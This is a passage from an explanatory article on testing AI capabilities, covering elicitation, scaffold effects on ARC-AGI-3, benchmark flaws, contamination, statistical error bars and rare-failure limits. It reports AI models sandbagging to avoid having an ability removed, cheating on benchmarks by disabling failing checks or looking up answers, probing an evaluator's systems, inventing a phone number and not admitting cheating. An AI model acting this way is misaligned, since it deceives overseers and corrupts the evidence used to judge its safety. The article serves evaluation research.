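A developer can find out fairly quickly, without waiting for a catastrophe, whether its hacking tests were misleading. Software maintainers can confirm a reported flaw within days, and security companies investigate real break-ins and sometimes find traces of AI use. Bengio and colleagues already describe growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. If a model that did poorly on simulated networks turned up in many successful attacks, testers would know that their simulations had missed something. This evidence is incomplete because victims do not report every attack and attackers can hide which tools they used.

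Biology has no comparable check. Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically carry out the plans people write in these trials, so the specialists' estimates of success remain projections. Attacks are also so rare that several years without one would provide little evidence of whether a pass mark was in the right place.

The nearest substitute is a record of what people ask models for. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons. Such cases show that people with relevant training use models for this kind of work, which helps in choosing whom to include in the next trial. They can't show how much the model's help would have increased anyone's chance of success, because there is no comparison group of similar scientists working without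 the model.

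## Getting the model's best performance, and telling when it falls short

A model may fail a test only because the testers ran it badly, so a score is a lower bound on capability. To rule out a danger, a developer needs an upper bound, a level that nobody could get the model to exceed, and no test provides one directly. The closest substitute is a failure after testers have tried everything an attacker might. Getting a model's best performance is called elicitation.

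Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, show how much elicitation can matter. The benchmark consists of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score compares the number of actions they take with the number that people needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got three very different scores on the same public games without any change to its weights.

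| Set-up | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official scaffold | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's scaffold, with two memory settings turned on | 38.3% |
| Schema, a scaffold designed by outside researchers | 95.4% |

### Prompt, scaffold and tools

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. Testers can explain the task more clearly, show an example or state what the marking rewards. Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly improved GPT-3's performance, but current reasoning models do this unprompted, so the gain has mostly disappeared. Other instructions may still help. For example, ARC Prize does not tell models how it scores them, so a model has no particular reason to use fewer actions. An attacker can usually tell a model exactly what would count as success, so testers should do the same when they test for dangerous capabilities.

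The scaffold determines what the model remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, as it does in its own products. With these changes, Sol also produced about a sixth as much text.

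In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how their scaffold, Schema, has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against past moves and use it to plan the next ones. They also reran every game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the better score, which accounts for some of the increase. Designers can study the public games while they improve a scaffold, so the scaffold may do less well on unfamiliar games. METR guards against this by choosing its scaffold on practice tasks that do not count towards the result.

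Claims about scaffolds often compare scores from different tests. NVIDIA (2026) describes raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its agent system, but the 30% is ARC Prize's figure for its unpublished games, while the 100% is for the public games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the unpublished games and 13.3% on the public ones with the official scaffold, so the public set is probably easier, and the whole difference cannot be attributed to NVIDIA's scaffold.

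Tools can add abilities the model lacks on its own. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes runs in which Astra could write and execute code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its human trials could not run code. The combined performance is the relevant measure for a safety assessment, because an attacker could also let the model run code.

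### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 10% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and 22 attempts give about 90%. At that rate, a tester who tries only once will usually see the model fail at a task that an attacker could probably get it to do by retrying.

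Attempts are not independent when the 10% is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. It succeeds in 10% of attempts, and after ten attempts at every task it has still solved only 10% of the tasks. If it instead has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, it would solve about 45% of the tasks after ten attempts at each.

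In METR's tests, GPT-5 came close to the first pattern. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance on each of the rest, its average success rate would be 50%. The formula would then predict that it solves 99.9% of the tasks within ten attempts, but it would actually solve about 67%. METR could see this pattern because it ran each task six times rather than once.

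Attempts can also depend on each other in a way that helps the attacker. Someone who reads the error message from a failed attempt can change the next one, so the chance of success rises as they go. The formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

Extra attempts help only people who can recognise the successful one, as with Anthropic's biology questions. That is easier in hacking, where code either breaks into a computer or doesn't. For a user who needs the model to be right every time, the relevant figure is how often all its attempts succeed, which is lower than its success rate on a single attempt.

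Evaluators should always report a score with the number of attempts the model was allowed. In a post about the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Simon Willison reports that the model scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of working out what a compiled program does. That score could come from a model that solved 99.2% of the tasks on its first attempt, or from one with a 70% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt (1 − 0.3⁴ = 99.2%).

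### Computing time per attempt

Most frontier models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before they act. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six effort levels. ARC Prize used its standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

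| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard scaffold, the gain from each step up in effort shrinks from 16 points to about 4 and then 3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical. With the adapter, Astra scored almost 97% even with reasoning turned off, although the standard-scaffold scores alone could reasonably suggest a limit not far above 63%. A curve that levels off shows that more of the same resource would add little, but a different scaffold may still add a great deal.

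More reasoning effort does not always improve performance or raise the cost. Astra did worse at the low setting than with no reasoning at all. The whole test cost about half as much at maximum effort as with no reasoning, presumably because Astra wasted fewer moves. Testers who try only one setting can easily miss the best one.

### Further training

Testers can also train the model a little more on examples of the task. This takes more time and requires access to the weights or the developer's training service, but it can reveal abilities that prompting does not. Anthropic's helpful-only models also help reveal abilities, because they do not refuse requests.

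Developers usually combine further training with other improvements, so it is hard to tell how much the training contributed to recent scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used an open-weight model and scored 75.56% on a set of ARC-AGI-3 games in nine hours on one graphics card. Its agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out. After six hours, one entry switched to weights with additional reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the results to many complementary choices and does not isolate the gain from training.

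When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the tests should include further training, because anyone will be able to do it after release. Tests of a closed model should include it too, because outsiders will probably find better prompts and scaffolds in the months after release, and the developer cannot wait for them. A model that does well after a little extra training may already have most of the ability that those later methods would bring out.

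### Whether to use 70% or 100%

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It used the provider adapter for that score and got 70.3% on the standard scaffold, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3 does not measure anything dangerous, but suppose the same two scores came from a hacking test, and the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that reached 80%. Only the higher score would require them. The developer should use that score, because keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history are ordinary features of OpenAI's products, which an attacker could use without any special skill.

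An elaborate scaffold contains some of its designers' intelligence. Schema, for instance, supplies a strategy that Sol might not have found alone, which is a good reason not to credit the whole 95% to the model. This matters less for safety, because a novice who could never design such a scaffold can download one. All the winning systems in this year's ARC Prize competition are open source.

Models should be compared using the same set-up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% without mentioning that the scaffolds differ. With the standard scaffold for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a very large improvement but much smaller than the page suggests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's use of the higher score in its launch. However, that title overstates the harness's role,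 since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games with much the same settings.

The standard scaffold also separates the newest models better.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize does not label the set-up behind Fable's 97.7%, but the figures for the other two models on the same page match their adapter runs. The three models are within 3 points of each other in the adapted set-up, where the test is nearly saturated, and 31 points apart on the standard scaffold. Fable is ahead of Astra on the standard scaffold but behind it in the adapted set-up.

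A common set-up can still favour one company's models. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, so a scaffold that discards this reasoning puts them at a disadvantage. When OpenAI published its own scores for Sol in July, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder reports. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish results both with and without such settings, clearly labelled. This is the best solution, because comparing models and assessing danger require different numbers.

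### Models that underperform on purpose

The methods above mostly assume that the model is not deliberately underperforming on the test. Such underperformance, called sandbagging, could make a dangerous model look safe no matter how good the scaffold is.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which models took an arithmetic test and were given documents about the consequences of their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when the documents gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when they indicated that a high score would lead the developer to remove its arithmetic ability. The experiment shows that a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when it sees a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

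Poor results in everyday use are much weaker evidence of sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among his worries about GPT-6.2 Astra, but he also finds that the model often misjudges what its user wants. An observer can't always tell which of the two caused a poor result.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise AISI ran to find out whether testers could detect sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which they had trained to underperform on certain tasks. A blue team of similar size then investigated the models without knowing how the red team had trained them. For a clear win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every model that was sandbagging and no more than 50% to every model that was not. It also had to present evidence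 that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others. Further training was much better at recovering the hidden ability. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. But this training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

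Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, also found that training worked best. They trained models to hide an ability unless the user supplied a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Prompting was enough on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task, only further training recovered the ability from the more resistant models.

These results suggest that testers can often measure a capability without first determining whether the model was sandbagging. If a model scores 40% before a small amount of training and 70% afterwards, the developer should base its risk assessment on the 70% score, whether the model was hiding the ability or had misunderstood the task. The cause still matters for deciding how much to trust the model's other results.

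Both studies used models that people had trained to underperform. A model that started underperforming by itself might be easier or harder to correct. Correcting a model through training also requires correct examples, which testers may not have for tasks that no human can do. A model that sandbags only on tests must be able to recognise them, an ability that evaluators measure separately.

### Signs of weak elicitation in a published report

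A reader can often spot weak elicitation without access to the model. One sign is a report that states "the model failed to complete the attack" without giving the number of attempts, the computing power allowed for each, and whether any run stopped because it reached the limit. Without these details, the result means little. The budget should also be realistic for the attacker in the threat model. Testing at $20 per attempt reveals little about what a group that could spend $20,000 could do with the model.

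Another sign is that the testers used only one scaffold, especially a generic one or one built for an older model. If they tried several, the report should give the score for each. A large difference between two reasonable scaffolds suggests that a third might score higher than both.

The report should also show how the score changes with effort. ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra does this well, giving costs and scores at six effort levels for each of two scaffolds. If ARC Prize had tested only the standard scaffold and stopped at high effort, it would have reported 54.8%, and readers could not have told from that number that the score was still rising.

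## Checking that a score means what it says

Even when testers get a model's best performance, faults in the test can make the score wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers widely used to track models' progress in software engineering, had several such faults.

### Broken tasks

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug that programmers fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code as it was before the fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests, some of which the programmers wrote for their fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by asking software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and keeping 500.

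The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, so OpenAI investigated whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct fix did not need, such as a function named `get_annotation` that the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, though its description covered only one.

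These percentages apply only to the hardest tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark of 500. If no correct fix could pass those 82 and all the other tasks were sound, a perfect programmer would score 84%, only 3 points above the best model. Scores that level off below 100% can therefore indicate broken tasks. Testers can check by reading the tasks that the strongest models keep failing. On question tests, they should also check the answer key wherever several strong models give the same "wrong" answer.

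OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Frontier models had nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, which would be impossible if every broken task rejected correct work. Some tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents chose it in 4.1%. Lenient tests make a model look more capable than it is, but in a test for a dangerous capability, overly strict ones are worse because they make the model look safer than it is.

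### Model graders

A program cannot mark an essay or a business plan, so testers often use another model as the grader. OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, to be marked by human experts. But *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that people commonly report results from a version marked by a language model.

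To check a model grader, testers can have experts mark a sample of the answers it graded. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 80% of the time would score 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10% = 78%, which is close to the truth. A model that is right 10% of the time would score 18.5%, nearly double its real success rate. The grader agrees with the experts on more than 90% of answers in both cases, so testers can't detect the problem from the overall agreement rate. They need to know separately how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones.

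### Contamination

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data. OpenAI noticed contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. One task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included, from memory, the approximate software version that had introduced the setting.

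OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because it believed gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

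Recall of this kind proves that a model has seen a task, but it doesn't show how many points that added to the model's score. To estimate the effect, testers compare results on old questions with those on new ones of the same kind. *CoEval* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then gave it 100 new ones.

| Model | Public questions | New questions |
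|---|---|---|
| Small model before memorising | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after memorising | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

After memorising, the small model beat GPT-4o mini on the public questions and lost to it on the new ones. It scored 26 points lower on the new questions than on the public ones. Memorisation accounts for about 16 of those points, because the gap was already about 10 points before the model memorised anything. Testers without an uncontaminated model for comparison cannot easily tell whether a lower score on new questions reflects contamination or harder questions.

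Another check is to hide part of a question, such as one of the answer options, and ask the model to fill it in. A model that has memorised the question can do this even when the rest of the text gives no clue. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this method to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on questions from existing benchmarks. Some correct guesses on the new questions probably came from patterns in the options, so a single correct guess is weak evidence of memorisation.

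Testers can also keep their questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a language and translation benchmark, publishes a leaderboard but only sample questions that are not part of the real test. Privacy makes it harder for outsiders to find broken tasks, and it does not prevent every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a private clinical genomics test with questions based on published case reports. A model trained on those reports may answer from memory, even though nobody leaked the questions. New questions can also follow a pattern so familiar that a model can answer without the reasoning they are supposed to test. For similar reasons, a recent publication date does not prove that a test is uncontaminated, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes.

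### Cheating during the test

A model cheats when it satisfies the scorer without doing the task, and some scorers make this very easy. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit the scoring of eight agent benchmarks. It scored 100% on six of them without solving any tasks. Running such an agent is a good way to check a scorer before using it, but it does not show how often ordinary models cheat.

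The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the logs of its own tests for cheating and published its findings in December 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found a published answer online three times and o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly did not fix the bug, in one case by switching off the check that was failing. In a test of whether models could make a server hang by exploiting a particular software flaw, GPT-4o flooded the server with random data instead.

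CAISI found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. Cheating succeeded more often in later hacking tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 tasks and found that they passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so about 15% of all runs passed by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis had tried to cheat in some runs. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that how developers train a model strongly affects how much it cheats.

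Testers can remove many opportunities to cheat. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet access in its hacking tests to approved websites and software package installation. It also rewrote its instructions, because some had not told models that they could not look up answers. Clear rules help but are not enough on their own. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the instructions.

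The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, using rates averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for models across the range.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
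| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. Its broad definition of cheating covers a run in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The rates therefore show how prone models are to cheat in these scenarios, and testers cannot use them to correct a model's score on a different test.

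### What 10% undetected cheating does to a score

Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of tasks without cheating. In 10% of its runs, regardless of how hard the task is, it cheats successfully and undetected. Its measured success rate is 0.90 × 40% + 10% = 46%. If it still cheats in 10% of runs, but only on tasks it would otherwise fail, its measured rate is 50%.

Cheating inflates a score much more when the model's real ability is low. If a model cheats in a random 10% of runs, it scores 82% if it can honestly solve 80% of the tasks, but 14.5%, almost three times its real rate, if it can honestly solve only 5%. Cheating therefore distorts results most on very hard tasks, which testers use to find out whether a model has begun to acquire a dangerous ability.

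Detecting the cheating does not fully solve the problem. If testers catch every case in the 40% example and count it as a failure, the score drops to 36%, which is too low because the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding those runs gives the correct 40% only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mainly on the hardest ones, the testers discard much of their evidence about the limits of its ability.

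This happened when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, whose detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had run on the same scaffold. R&D World reports that Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

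### When a test is used up

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, shows how quickly a test can approach that point. The best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published the benchmark in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% using tools, which may account for part of the increase.

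That is a gain of about 3 points a month. At that rate, models would reach 100% in less than nine months. If 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 90%, a level models would reach in just over five months. Progress usually slows near the top, but testers should have a replacement ready well before then.

When models saturate a benchmark, testers most often respond by building a harder version. Kapoor and colleagues list SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks that gained successors within two years, along with METR's time-horizon suite, whose replacement soon reached its ceiling too. Testers can also remove flawed questions, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did to produce a refined set of 1,000 questions, or keep the same tasks and measure how consistently a model succeeds or how much each success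 costs. A saturated test of a dangerous capability can no longer help show that a model lacks that capability, so the developer needs harder tests or other evidence before deciding on release.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript is a full log of an agent's test run, including its instructions, comments and actions. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI argues for studying transcripts alongside pass rates, partly because a pass rate alone cannot show whether a model could solve more tasks with more engineering. A transcript may show, for example, that an agent failed only because a website blocked it.

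Transcripts can also contain the most important result of a test. AISI once made a hacking task impossible to solve by setting it up incorrectly. The model responded by running code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A table of results would have recorded this run as an ordinary failure.

People cannot read every transcript of a large evaluation, and spot checks easily miss rare cheating. CAISI uses several AI reviewers to flag suspicious runs, which people then check. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that the reviewers missed. The reviewers became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating.

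Asking the model whether it cheated works much less well. In AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks so that software can reliably count how often models use them, but a model may still find other shortcuts that nobody planned.

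### Long trials in the real world

Benchmark tasks have to be precise enough for a program to mark, which also makes them easy to train on. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing benchmarks with what they call open-world evaluations. In these, an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world, and experts study in detail what it did. People can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested.

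For their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, provide a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass Apple's review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Writing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The agent also gave Apple an invented phone number, which was visible in the log but would not show up in a score based only on whether the app was published.

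Kapoor and colleagues argue that one well-documented success in a trial like this is enough to show what an agent can do under favourable conditions, and that it can warn people about an ability before it becomes widespread. Testers need large samples, they say, only to measure average performance. Each trial usually has a sample of one, nobody can repeat it exactly, and the human help makes it hard to say what the agent achieved alone. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits and agree that such trials cannot rank models.

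The reply is convincing for successes, but a single failed trial is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. Successes can also mislead if readers don't know how many attempts preceded them. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget where possible, documenting every human intervention and publishing the logs.

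## How much a result can vary by chance, and how to look for rare failures

Even when nobody cheats and every task is sound, a model's score can overstate or understate its real ability by chance. Results vary from run to run, and the testers may happen to pick tasks that suit the model. Statistics can show how large these effects are likely to be.

### Error bars on a single score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60 successes in 100 tasks it is 0.049, which gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 70%. If testers repeated the evaluation many times with fresh tasks, about 95% of such intervals should contain the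 true success rate. Halving the interval takes four times as many tasks.

This formula fails on small tests. It uses the observed score to estimate how much scores vary, so a model that passes 20 tasks out of 20 appears to have no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising:

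(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% | 50.2% to 69.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

A simple Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates as equally likely works about as well. It gives 83.9% to 99.9% for the last row. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but tests for dangerous capabilities are often far smaller. AISI's tests, for example, used ten attempts at each simulated network.

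### Why 600 runs can be worth 138

Both formulas assume independent results, but repeated runs of one task tend to agree. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this overlap as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, the overall rate is also 50% and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two thirds of the tasks have a success rate 0.5 away from the average, so the variance between tasks is ⅔ × 0.5² = 0.167. Dividing this by the total variance gives a ρ of about 0.67.

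When each task is run *m* times, testers should divide the total number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get the equivalent number of independent runs. Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. For 100 tasks with six runs each, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.67 = 4.35, so the 600 runs are equivalent to about 138 independent ones. The margin of error is 8.3 points, but a tester who treated all 600 runs as independent would report 4.0. Running each task a thousand times would only reduce the margin to 8.0 points, while running 600 different tasks once each would reduce it to 4.0.

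Testers sometimes turn down a model's randomness setting to make repeated runs agree. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the smallest variance testers could achieve.

### Which tasks the score describes

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI. NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

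In the example with 600 runs, the margin of error is about 2.3 points for benchmark accuracy, where the only uncertainty comes from tasks with mixed results, and 8.3 points for generalized accuracy. The naive margin of 4.0 points is wrong for both. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer worried about misuse needs the generalized figure, since attackers will not stick to the tasks in the test.

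Different tasks can also overlap, as when several questions are about the same passage. Miller found that on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large. The test was therefore as informative as about 1,030 independent questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 arithmetic problems from a benchmark built on templates. The standard deviation of scores across sets was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each set had ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

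Testers can correct for this afterwards only if the test has enough separate sources. Qiu also drew sets of 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks from a single software project. A standard correction, which resamples whole projects, produced intervals that never contained the true score, because data from one project can't show how projects differ. Estimating the correlation from earlier models' results worked much better, and those intervals contained the true score about 94% of the time. This method worked less well for scores that count the best of 16 attempts.

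NIST's guidance also demonstrates mixed models, which estimate both each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In tests on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, mixed models often gave narrower intervals than averaging did. They require more assumptions, but evaluators can partly check these, and an odd difficulty estimate can expose a faulty question. AISI's HiBayES software does similar analyses of tasks that are grouped into fields and run repeatedly.

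### Comparing two models

If two models score 60% and 70% on separate sets of 100 tasks, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could easily be luck. Testers can reduce that margin by giving both models the same tasks. Suppose both models solve 58 tasks, the first alone solves 2, the second alone solves 12, and neither solves the other 28. The scores are still 60% and 70%, but the gap comes entirely from the 14 tasks that only one model solved. The margin of error falls to about 7 points, which makes the second model's lead hard to attribute to chance.

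Testers need more questions to detect a smaller gap between two models. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *d*, with a 5% risk of seeing a gap where none exists, they need about 7.85 × V / d² questions, where V is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a question. Miller uses V = 1/9 and a gap of 3 percentage points, which gives 969 questions, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. The assumptions in Miller's example actually imply V = 1/12, which gives about 730 questions, but they leave out the randomness between runs. Including it, with one run per question and the same spread of difficulty, raises the number to about 3,600.

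### What a clean test says about rare failures

When a model fails none of *N* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/N. A model with failure rate *r* passes every trial with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, and that probability drops to 5% when *r* is about 3/N. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3%. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day.

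Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.003% takes about 100,000 trials without a failure, and even that rate would mean 30 failures a day at a million uses a day. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of trials. Both limits also assume that the grader notices every failure and that the trials resemble real use. If each prompt either always or never causes the failure, running 100 prompts 1,000 times each gives no more information than running each once, so the limit is 3% despite the 100,000 trials.

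Finding an unfamiliar kind of failure takes more trials than setting an upper limit on the rate of a known one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI needed about 700,000 conversations to look for new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at rates of 0.003% or more (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. At a rate of 0.003%, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 examples of a given kind on average, so fewer than ten would be very unlikely.

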